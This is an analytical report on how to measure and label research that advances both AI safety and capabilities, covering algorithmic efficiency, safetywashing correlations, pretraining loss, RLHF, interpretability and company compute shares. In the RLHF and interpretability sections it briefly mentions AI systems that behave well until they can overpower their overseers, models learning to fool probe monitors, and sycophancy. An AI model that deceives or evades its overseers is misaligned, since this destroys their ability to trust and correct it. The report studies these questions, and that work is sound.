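Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated from hundreds of published language models that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the innovations behind this gain. Most of the changes they tested on small models gave less than 2× each. Even after adding estimates from other studies for better data, better tokenizers (which split text into the pieces a model reads) and mixture-of-experts designs (which run only part of the network on each piece), they could at first account for less than 100×.

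Gundlach and colleagues found much of the rest by repeating the comparison at several sizes. The LSTM, the network design that the Transformer replaced, fell further behind as compute grew. It needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extended the two curves to the compute of a notable 2023 model, about 1.3 × 10²² operations.

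| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better division of compute between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | About 3,360× | 100% |

On this account, two innovations made up 88% of the progress, and many refinements made up the remaining 12%. A classifier that gives each capability paper equal weight would badly misrepresent such a history.

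The 352× figure is an extrapolation, however. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters. Training a model that size in the standard way takes around 10¹⁷ operations, so the curves probably extend about five orders of magnitude past the data. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, tokenizers, errors in the slopes or many small innovations they didn't test could explain the gap.

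### Why a small experiment can misjudge a method

A method whose gain grows with compute may show no gain, or even a loss, in a small-scale test. For example, if the gain is (C/C₀)^0.2, where C₀ is the compute at which the method breaks even, it is 0.63× at a tenth of C₀ and 10× at 100,000 times C₀. A university team could measure the effect correctly at the smaller scale and conclude that the method wastes compute, even though it would be valuable to a frontier company working at the larger scale.

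Something similar happened with the division of compute between model size and data. A 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. A different rule replaced this one in 2022, and later researchers traced the 2020 paper's error partly to the small models in its experiments. The two rules give nearly the same efficiency in the range the 2020 paper tested and diverge only above it.

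*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson et al., 2025) proposes comparing a new method with the old one at a baseline level of compute and again at a higher level. If the gains are similar at both levels, the paper calls the advance compute-independent. If the gain appears mainly at the higher level, it calls the advance compute-dependent. Researchers may well discover a compute-dependent method in a small experiment, because the label refers only to the level of compute at which the full benefit appears. The check is sensible, but it covers only two levels of compute and can't rule out a change above the higher one.

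The baseline matters as much as the scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use a mixture-of-experts design. Their compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2× when measured against ordinary Transformers. The gain over LSTMs grows without any new invention, because LSTMs use the extra compute less and less effectively. Classifying capability research requires asking whether a method improves frontier models, so the right baseline is whatever the best developers already use, though outsiders mostly don't know what that is.

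A badly tuned baseline can also make a method look better than it is. Gundlach and colleagues could hardly get Transformers to train at larger batch sizes with stochastic gradient descent, an older way of updating a network, so the newer Adam optimizer looked much better. But they cite work by Srećković and colleagues that found very little difference between the two with the right settings.

Some useful advances have a gain of about 1× even when measured accurately. Flash Attention, a way of arranging calculations on a chip, saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations. RMSNorm, the rescaling step in Barnett's catalog, gives a modest gain in efficiency, but its main attraction is that it makes training runs less likely to fail. A company training a frontier model would count both as progress.

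### Measuring the side effects of safety work

Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* proposes that safety papers report their effect on measures of general capability alongside the safety result, so that readers can see whether the work also advances general capabilities.

To interpret a method's effects on safety and general accuracy, readers also need to know how the two scores are usually related across models. Suppose a method raises a model's safety score by 10 points and its general accuracy by 4. If ordinary models with 4 extra points of accuracy also tend to score 8 points higher on the safety test, the method raised the safety score by only 2 points more than expected from its accuracy gain.

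Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, set out to measure such trends. (Hendrycks and Mazeika are among the coauthors, and the newer paper describes their earlier one as a philosophical discussion with narrow empirical analysis.) "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting capability improvements as safety progress. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. Rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
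2. Find the table's first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most.
3. Use those weights to give each model a single capabilities score. Among the chat models they list, scores ran from −7.56 for a small Qwen model to 4.85 for a large Mixtral one.
4. Rank the models by capabilities score and by safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

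If five models have the same order on both lists except that the second and third swap places, the Spearman correlation is 0.9. Ren and colleagues call the result the capabilities correlation. They calculated it for 27 base models, which have had only pretraining, and 26 chat models. The first component captured 78.3% of the variance in capability scores for the base models and 70.8% for the chat models, so a single number describes general ability fairly well. They also calculated a correlation with training compute for the 21 chat models whose compute they could find or estimate.

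| What the test measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that people or AI judges prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Recognizing moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Behaving well in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |
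| Avoiding social bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Questions for experiments on supervising stronger models | GPQA | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| | QuALITY | 88.8% | 91.6% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so several safety benchmarks correlate with general capability at least as strongly as capability benchmarks correlate with each other. MT-Bench, one of the two preference tests, is among them, and the other, Chatbot Arena, falls only slightly short. This supports Hendrycks and Mazeika's argument that preference learning can make models smarter.

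Benchmarks on the same subject can correlate differently with capabilities. Scores on tests of moral knowledge rise with capability, while scores on tests of moral behavior fall. In the BBQ benchmark, scores on the ambiguous questions have a correlation of −37.3% with capability, but scores on the unambiguous questions, which serve as a check on plain question answering, have a correlation of 76.8%. Ren and colleagues object that Google DeepMind has presented scores on the unambiguous questions as a safety result.

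### How far the correlations can be trusted

Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low, but 26 models are too few to apply that threshold with much confidence. A measured correlation of 33%, like Discrim-Eval's, has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly −6% to 64%, and MT-Bench's 79% could be anything from about 57% to 90%. These intervals assume independent models, but many of the 26 come from the same few families, so the real uncertainty is larger. The correlations measured as high probably are high, but it is much less clear that those measured as low are below 40%.

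Ren and colleagues also count negative correlations as low. This makes sense for their purpose, since nobody can present a bigger model as a safety advance on a test where bigger models do worse. But the −66.8% correlation for sycophancy is substantial, and it suggests that capability research was making sycophancy worse, which a funder would want to know.

Ren and colleagues' verdict on GPQA and QuALITY seems too harsh. These are sets of hard questions, so more capable models answer more of them correctly. Researchers use them to test whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger model, and the relevant result is how much the supervision helps, not the model's raw score. Ren and colleagues reply that current evaluations don't separate the effect of supervision from general ability. This criticism is fair for many papers in the area, but the correlations in the table don't establish it.

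The results also come from language models available by 2024, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. Once the best models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, their ranking on it is mostly noise, and correlations found in older models may not hold for newer ones.

### Correlation across models and the effect of one method

A capabilities correlation describes a benchmark across a particular set of models, not the effect of any one method. Suppose a method adds 10 points to a model's safety score without changing its general capabilities. If every developer adopts it, no model changes rank and the correlation stays the same. If only the developers of the most capable models adopt it, perhaps because they have the largest safety teams, the correlation rises, and the benchmark looks more like a capability test even though the method improved only safety. Conversely, a method aimed at a benchmark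 with a correlation near zero can improve general capabilities as a side effect.

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy across chat models, so it is nearly useless for showing that one model is better calibrated than another. Another measure, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy. They accept that the Brier score may still isolate calibration well when a researcher compares several techniques on a single model.

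So a safety paper needs the same kind of experiment as a capability paper, in which one starting model is trained with and without the method and tested on both kinds of benchmark. In the earlier example, the experiment gives the gains of 10 and 4 points, and the trend across models gives the 8 points that a reader should have expected anyway. But the experiment measures only the method's immediate effect, which doesn't include any gains that come later if another team turns the method into something that improves every frontier model.

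### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

Classifying a result by its measured effect on capabilities assumes an agreed measure of general capability, and OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether pretraining loss can be that measure. Pachocki (2026) argues that it can in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, using perplexity, which carries the same information because loss is its logarithm. OpenAI measures perplexity on some of its own code, held back from training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

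There is a good case for using loss as the measure. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss also still works when models have solved the older benchmarks.

Kaplan objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, and he supported this with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) presents those scores alongside the losses.

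| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Loss and the index rank GPT-4o's two successors in opposite order. Compared with GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 lowered loss by 0.028 and gained 10 points on the index, while o3 lowered loss by only 0.002 but gained 22 points. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) concludes that a limit on loss alone could stop the weaker model and let the stronger one through. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but rose from 130 to 140 on the index.

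These comparisons are between finished models, which differ in more than one method, and a one-point gain on the index may not represent the same gain in ability at 130 as at 150. Still, the two measures give such different results that even the date of the field's recent acceleration depends on which one is used. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared and companies turned to reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) places the acceleration in OpenAI's loss data in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and 0.156 a year afterwards.

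Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Anyone who classified research from those years by its effect on loss would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI did very little capability research.

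*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much of the progress in open models doesn't show up in loss. Ivanov took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured the loss of the base model behind each, and fitted a line that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from that loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so loss missed about half of the progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%). Ivanov doesn't know whether this holds for closed models.

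Loss has problems even as a measure of pretraining. Each company tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not the levels. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Critics also suspected that testing on code favors recent models because developers train them more heavily on code, but Ivanov got similar results with code, web text and other writing. Loss can also fail to reflect ability at all. In Ivanov's example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is.

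Training compute, the other obvious measure, does not help classify methods designed to use less of it. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

An analyst can calculate compute-equivalent gains from benchmark scores instead of loss. Epoch AI does something similar when it combines its capabilities index with data on training compute to separate the effects of more compute from those of better software. The choice between loss and benchmarks can change how a result is classified. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the move from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But reinforcement learning on top of an unchanged base model has, by construction, a gain of exactly 1× on pretraining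 loss, meaning no improvement. The same is true of learning from human preferences. It would therefore have no capability externality by Pachocki's measure, but possibly a large one by a measure like Chatbot Arena.

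## How should research that advances both safety and capabilities be labelled?

The most informative label for research that advances both safety and capabilities gives a separate score for each effect, with a date. Putting each project in a single class leaves out one of the effects, and the choice of class can nearly halve the reported share of safety research.

Comparing models trained with and without a method isn't enough to set its safety or capabilities score, because another team might have found the same method later. If that would have taken another year, the safety researchers who found it first brought its benefits and harms forward by a year. The disputes about preference learning and interpretability are largely about how much longer other teams would have taken to find the same methods.

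### Learning from human preferences

Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to train it on people's judgments of its actions' likely consequences. He expected problems, since consequences are hard to judge and a capable system might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers. But most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might fail. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people could study its failures and build on it.

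Some critics doubt RLHF's safety benefit, arguing that it teaches a model to avoid whatever raters recognize as bad, which can hide problems instead of fixing them. Christiano replies that researchers can still study those problems by training models without RLHF, and that developers would have hidden them with cruder fixes if they hadn't had RLHF. He agrees that progress on RLHF isn't automatically progress on alignment.

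ChatGPT is the main evidence that RLHF improved capabilities. A critic commenting on the post called RLHF the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano gave more weight to the stronger underlying model, the free chat interface, and the public's ignorance of earlier progress.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison was between two OpenAI models. The company tuned text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers and trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested real but modest differences, though the models' training data may also have differed. The critic later cited Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which apparently lacked RLHF and behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly.

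Experiments on small models don't show a consistent gain from preference training. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares six methods. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters had an average score of 6.33 before preference training. Five of the methods left it between 6.23 and 6.62, and the sixth cut it to 2.12. PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for text-davinci-003, lowered the Llama model's score by 0.10 and raised another small model's by the same amount. Larger models may respond differently.

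Part of this dispute is about the word "capability", which can mean what a model is able to do or how easily people can get it to do what they want. RLHF clearly makes models easier to direct. Christiano thinks that it adds little to the abilities that make AI dangerous, and that it speeds up AI development mainly by making products more useful and so more profitable.

Christiano argues that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway, or something about as good, once it mattered commercially. He guesses his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He also thinks holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then to catch up more abruptly.

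The critic's best reply is that no other company focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT. Anthropic had one, but many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, as someone who would have developed RLHF anyway. The critic answered that Schulman also cared about safety, so his example wasn't independent evidence. That objection is fair, but Christiano's view also predicts the lack of other teams, because the method had not yet become commercially important.

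Christiano and the critic ended up closer than they began. The critic credited ChatGPT with about $10 billion of extra AI investment, out of his estimated total of $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2% to 5% once he saw how broadly the critic had counted investment. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while the critic's guess was closer to 8 to 16 weeks. Both guesses concern ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF was one part of it.

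Another commenter objected that if RLHF was inevitable, Christiano's work had no safety benefit either. Christiano answered that doing things sooner and differently matters. That applies to the harms too, since when a method arrives a year early, safety researchers have an extra year to study it and companies have an extra year to sell it. Inevitability therefore reduces both the benefit and the harm, and doesn't show which is larger.

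### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers want to detect misbehavior that a model's answers don't reveal. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely and towards work that should help safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who only read the text may miss more. The team also investigates why models misbehaved in incidents such as cyberattacks on real systems.

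The early evidence of a capability gain comes from alternatives to the Transformer. Anthropic researchers had described induction heads, parts of a Transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current text and predict what came after it. *Interpretability externalities case study* notes that the designers of H3, a language-model architecture from December 2022, named this research as an inspiration. The computation for attention in a standard Transformer grows with the square of the text's length *n*, while the corresponding computation in H3 grows with *n* log *n*. Doubling a text from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens therefore multiplies this computation by 4 in a Transformer and by about 2.2 in H3. The papers on two later designs, Hyena and Mamba, cited the same research.

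A paper's statement that earlier research inspired it is weak evidence that the research caused the advance. Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher, responded to the case study by saying that, as far as he knew, no capability advance of this kind had contributed to state-of-the-art models. Another researcher gave interpretability little credit for Mamba, because people had long studied how models perform on toy tasks.

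Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) provided more direct evidence in *Features as Rewards*. They trained a model to hallucinate less, using rewards from probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state. A summary by the startup Goodfire of its own work, also titled *Features as Rewards*, reports fewer hallucinations without unwanted side effects, and strong gains from using extra computation when the model answers. Many people would call the reduction in hallucinations a safety improvement, and any company selling a chatbot would want it too.

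Other researchers want to go further in this direction. Goodfire's *Intentional design* describes a plan to control what a model learns from each piece of training data. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls for interpretability findings to guide new training algorithms and architectures. Another survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), already sorts applications of interpretability into alignment, capability and efficiency. OpenAI has discussed acquiring Goodfire or working with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. That shows commercial interest, but a company might want interpretability for safety, capabilities or both.

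The two cases also overlap. Ai2, a nonprofit that builds open models, describes how Goodfire used interpretability to trace unwanted behavior that appeared after preference training to individual training examples. Goodfire then tested fixes that kept the broader capability gains. Developers have more reason to use preference training if they can remove its side effects.

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) collects arguments about the likely balance between the research's effects on safety and capabilities. It notes that most capability advances came from high-level insights and trial and error, with very little help from detailed knowledge of networks. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers consulted, said that techniques for making a network easier to interpret often make it perform worse. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google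 DeepMind, thought a large, open research field was worth some capability gains. *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* argues that interpretability tools help alignment much more than capabilities when people use them correctly.

Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that interpretability's value for capabilities grows in proportion to its value for alignment. If so, the lack of capability gains by 2023 showed only that the field wasn't yet good at understanding models. One contributor thought that aligning models properly would require understanding them well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand. Someone who understood models that well could probably also design better ones.

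Researchers disagree about how well they understand today's models. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports on an optimistic essay by Nick Cammarata and a reply from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who says researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work inside. If Hilton and the proportionality argument are both right, most of interpretability's effects on safety and capabilities are still to come.

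The strongest counterfactual argument against open publication is that capabilities researchers would make more use of any general insight, because they far outnumber alignment researchers and have an easier problem. A commenter on the H3 case study concluded that researchers should study models' values specifically, since those findings would mostly help alignment. Another replied that one more way to improve models adds little to the many that capabilities researchers already have, while a first workable approach to alignment could help alignment researchers a lot. Counting researchers therefore can't settle the question, and nobody has measured how much either group gains.

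### Should safety research avoid helping capabilities?

Hendrycks and Mazeika think safety researchers can and should avoid capability externalities. Researchers could teach models about more lasting values, such as knowledge and friendship, instead of training them on which answers users prefer. They could also work on honesty and calibration instead of making models more accurate to make them truthful. Hendrycks and Mazeika reject the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study future dangers. They say that plenty of neglected problems can be studied without advancing capabilities, and that other people will build the stronger models anyway.

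In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the separation of safety and capabilities a "false dichotomy". He wrote that the two often have to advance together, and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. He also wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to rise. Checking that ratio requires measuring the two separately, so his view is a reason not to label research as only safety or only capabilities, but the two effects should still be distinguished.

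Other researchers go further and look for safety methods that improve capabilities. The alignment tax is what developers give up by making a system aligned instead of building an unaligned alternative. A safety method with a negative alignment tax would make the model more capable, so even a company with no interest in safety would adopt it. Supporters give RLHF as an early example, since GPT-4 is both more useful and safer than the pretrained model it came from. They reason that companies will build more capable models anyway, so it would be better if the most profitable way to do so were also safe.

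One objection is that RLHF teaches a model both to answer questions, which makes it more useful and possibly more dangerous, and to refuse dangerous requests, which makes it safer and slightly less useful. RLHF can therefore improve capabilities overall even if the safety training alone reduces them. Another objection is that dangerous AI could remain easier to build than safe AI even if safety methods improved models on average.

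The claim about adoption is plausible, but it doesn't require a negative tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper on improving alignment by adding synthetic data to a model's early training, argues that developers are more likely to use safety methods that are simple and sacrifice little capability. A small positive tax might therefore be acceptable.

Avoiding capability externalities entirely may be impossible. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems could hold back capabilities, because developers can't make good use of systems they can't control. Solving those problems would then speed up AI even if it didn't raise a model's test scores.

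Another view is that the effect of research depends on who uses it and how. A method that makes models follow instructions helps a company ship products and build better coding tools for its own staff. An interpretability tool might help an outside auditor find a dangerous flaw, or help a developer train the next model faster. On this view, an accurate label would have to describe the likely users as well as the research. A funder considering one project can sensibly take those users into account, but a classifier that reads abstracts can't.

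### How much does safety research depend on frontier models?

Altman's remark about OpenAI's best safety work also raises the reverse question of how much safety research needs capable models. A 2026 study examined 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, drawn from three reviews of technical safety research. For 477 of them, a language model found enough evidence to score how much the central result depended on frontier capabilities.

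| Score | Meaning | All 477 | 96 most cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | The result needed no AI model (12.4% of all), or a model behind the frontier was enough (52.0%) | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| 3 | Stronger models materially helped, but the result also held below the frontier | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| 4 | The result needed frontier capabilities or access | 2.7% | 7.3% |

So stronger models often helped, but safety researchers rarely needed the strongest ones. The most-cited works, those with at least 45.8 citations a year, depended more on the strongest models. However, the 7.3% figure represents only seven papers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 14%.

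Dependence also varied by subject. Interpretability had 104 scored works, of which 86.5% scored 1 or 2. In evaluations and benchmarks, 62.5% scored 3.

The study's hand check covered only ten labels. The model's score matched in five and was off by one level in the rest. None of the ten involved a score of 4, so the error rate for the most important class is unknown. In a sample of 100, the standard prompt found no frontier-dependent work, but a prompt with a lower threshold for that score found 5%. The study also doesn't cover unpublished research inside frontier companies, where dependence is probably highest.

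Faster progress may not help safety research, even where stronger models do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if companies replace models twice as quickly, safety researchers have half as long to use each generation.

These scores show what safety research needed from capabilities, not what it later contributed to them (its capability externalities). The first work on RLHF would probably have scored 2 because it came before large language models, yet RLHF may affect capabilities more than any other safety method. Similarly, a funder can't tell from a low score for interpretability whether the work will help someone build a better model.

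### Four labeling schemes

The LessWrong analysis of conference papers shows how much the labeling scheme matters. It includes 457 papers on alignment training, the group closest to preference learning, and 657 on interpretability. Together, these make up 48% of its safety papers if none is in both groups. The table labels each group as a whole, which is crude because most of these papers probably had no effect on any frontier model.

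| Scheme | Alignment training | Interpretability | Safety share of all 55,794 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class, by topic | Safety | Safety | 4.2% |
| One class, by apparent main effect | Capability | Safety | 3.4% |
| One class, with any capability gain counted as capability | Capability | Capability | 2.2% |
| Multiple labels | Both | Both | 4.2%, of which 2.0 points are also capability |
| Fractional credit | Half safety, half capability | Half safety, half capability | 3.2% |
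| Separate scores | Safety moderate, capability high | Safety moderate, capability low | No single share; 3.4% if only work with a low capability score counts |

The advantage of mutually exclusive classes is that their shares add up to 100%. But the safety share depends on the rule for borderline cases. Here, changing that rule lowers the share from 4.2% to 2.2%, even though the research is the same.

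If a paper can have more than one label, readers can see the overlap, but the category percentages will add up to more than 100%. The labels also don't show how large either effect is. A preference-learning method that every major company uses would get the same two labels as an interpretability paper that inspired an architecture nobody adopted.

Fractional credit brings the total back to 100%, but the fractions are usually arbitrary. It also implies that research contributes less to safety whenever it contributes more to capabilities. Suppose interpretability proves more useful for capabilities than expected, and an analyst lowers its safety fraction from a half to a quarter. The reported safety share falls by 0.3 percentage points, even though the research is just as useful for safety as before. Fractions make more sense for dividing costs, such as a project's budget, than for describing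 the project's effects.

Separate scores for safety and capabilities avoid this problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) takes a similar approach to methods aimed at ten alignment failures, measuring both the improvement in alignment and whether the model kept its abilities in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions. It warns that the methods might harm abilities it didn't test. They might also improve some of those abilities, and a label for capability externalities would have to record gains as well as losses. The safety score should also exclude any safety improvement that a general capability gain would have produced anyway. Capabilities correlations can help estimate how much to exclude.

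The safety and capabilities scores need different kinds of evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that capability research shows what a system can do on average, while alignment research must show that nobody can make the system do certain things. A model that behaves well in 99.9% of tests may still be unsafe because of the other 0.1%. Subtracting one score from the other, or dividing them as Altman's ratio requires, would therefore give a number with no clear meaning.

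A reasonable entry for preference learning would list a moderate safety effect, a large effect on usefulness, and a counterfactual speed-up of between days and a few months. One for interpretability would list a growing safety effect, a small capability effect so far, and large uncertainty about both. These judgments take expert time, so nobody could make them for 55,794 papers. Multiple labels are a workable substitute when counting the whole literature, and analysts could reserve separate scores for the few methods that developers use.

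### When a label goes out of date

A label that was right at publication can become wrong as models change. In 2017, many researchers thought RLHF was impractical, and a careful analyst might have given it low scores for both safety and capabilities, but five years later it was used to train ChatGPT. Christiano concedes that most of the follow-up work didn't do well with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models. Debate, a method in which models argue opposing sides for a human judge, needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected before it became interesting.

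The safety score can also fall once a method becomes standard. Companies now have commercial reasons to improve preference learning, so a safety researcher who makes it slightly better may add little to what companies would have done anyway. The researcher might contribute more by studying failures that preference learning doesn't fix.

The uses and aims of interpretability research are also changing. In 2023 the main worry was that publications might inspire new architectures, but developers can now use probes directly in training. This could reduce the probes' safety value, because a model trained to satisfy a probe might learn to fool it. Nanda raised this possibility in 2023, but Goodfire reports that its probe still worked as a monitor after training. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from reverse-engineering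 networks to solving practical safety problems. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic a year later.

Revising labels can distort trends if analysts apply the new rule only to new papers. If they began classifying alignment training as capability research in 2027 and left earlier years alone, the share of research labelled as safety would drop that year even if researchers were doing the same work. Analysts can avoid this by applying the new rule to earlier years too. They should also keep the original labels and their dates, so that people can judge a past funding decision by what the funder could have known at the time.

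## How much of AI companies' compute goes to capability research?

The two leading AI companies with usable figures have spent most of their compute budgets on research and development, and capability research probably takes most of that. Research and development took roughly three quarters of OpenAI's compute budget in 2024 and about 60% of Anthropic's in 2025. Outsiders can't tell how much of this spending made models more capable. The best evidence on safety's share comes from Anthropic, which put it at about 6% of research compute in one week of July 2026.

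### What a company does with its compute

Research compute is the computing power a company uses for experiments, data generation and training new models, rather than for serving customers. Outsiders can estimate the total fairly well for some companies, but not most of its parts.

| Use | What it includes | What outsiders can estimate it from |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Running models for people and businesses | Leaked financial documents, or revenue and profit margins |
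| Final training runs | The runs that produce released models | Technical reports, or the number of chips, the length of the run and chip prices |
| Experiments | Trial runs at various sizes, failed runs, models the company never releases | Only together with data generation, by subtracting final runs from all research compute |
| Data generation | Synthetic text, and models' attempts at practice problems | Only together with experiments |
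| Safety research | Experiments meant to reduce harm | The company's own disclosures |
| Misuse monitoring | Models that check conversations for dangerous requests | The company's own disclosures |
| Idle capacity | Spare chips, downtime, new racks not yet in use | The company's own disclosures |

Some of these uses involve the same operation, inference, which means running a model. A company runs a model to answer customers, and also to produce attempts at problems during reinforcement learning. Dean and Larsen class these attempts as internal inference, along with evaluations and the company's own coding agents. A figure for "inference" may therefore cover only customers or include a good deal of research. Companies can also use customer conversations in research. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, 19% of compute serves customers and another 2% serves customers whose conversations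 the company later trains on.

### Research against customers

Epoch AI based its estimate for OpenAI in 2024 on press reports of financial documents that the company had shown investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized over multiple years", so the last figure was only one year's share of the cost. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. It then added training and research together, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates them, and got $5 billion, or 74% of the $6.8 billion total.

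The assumption about accounting doesn't matter much. If OpenAI had recorded the whole cost in one year, research and training would come to $4 billion, or 69% of the total. Spreading it over three years would give $6 billion, or 77%. A bigger limitation is that the documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter. They also presumably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, so the 74% describes OpenAI's budget and not all the computing done with its models.

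For Anthropic, Epoch AI used press reports of the company's projections from December 2025. Anthropic expected to spend $4.1 billion on training that year, which Epoch AI treats as all of its research compute. It also expected a gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, which leaves $2.7 billion as the cost of serving customers. If that cost were all compute, research would account for 60% of the $6.8 billion Anthropic spent on compute in total.

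Research may have become a smaller part of OpenAI's compute budget since 2024. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to reach about $9 billion in 2025. It also reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. If both figures are right, research took a little over half of the 2025 budget, but they come from separate estimates, so this is only weak evidence that the share fell. Even if it did, these figures imply that spending on research compute grew by 80% in a year.

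Google and Meta are harder to assess because outsiders don't know how much compute their AI labs have. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies own about a third of the world's AI compute, but Google rents much of its capacity to cloud customers, and both companies run large recommendation systems. Epoch AI's "first-pass guess" is that each lab gets about half of its parent's compute. Counting chips by owner can also mislead because SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

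### Experiments against final training runs

Final training runs took less than a quarter of research compute at all three companies that Denain and Wu could examine in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). Two of the three, MiniMax and Z.ai, are smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. People who discuss the cost of a frontier model often mean its final training run.

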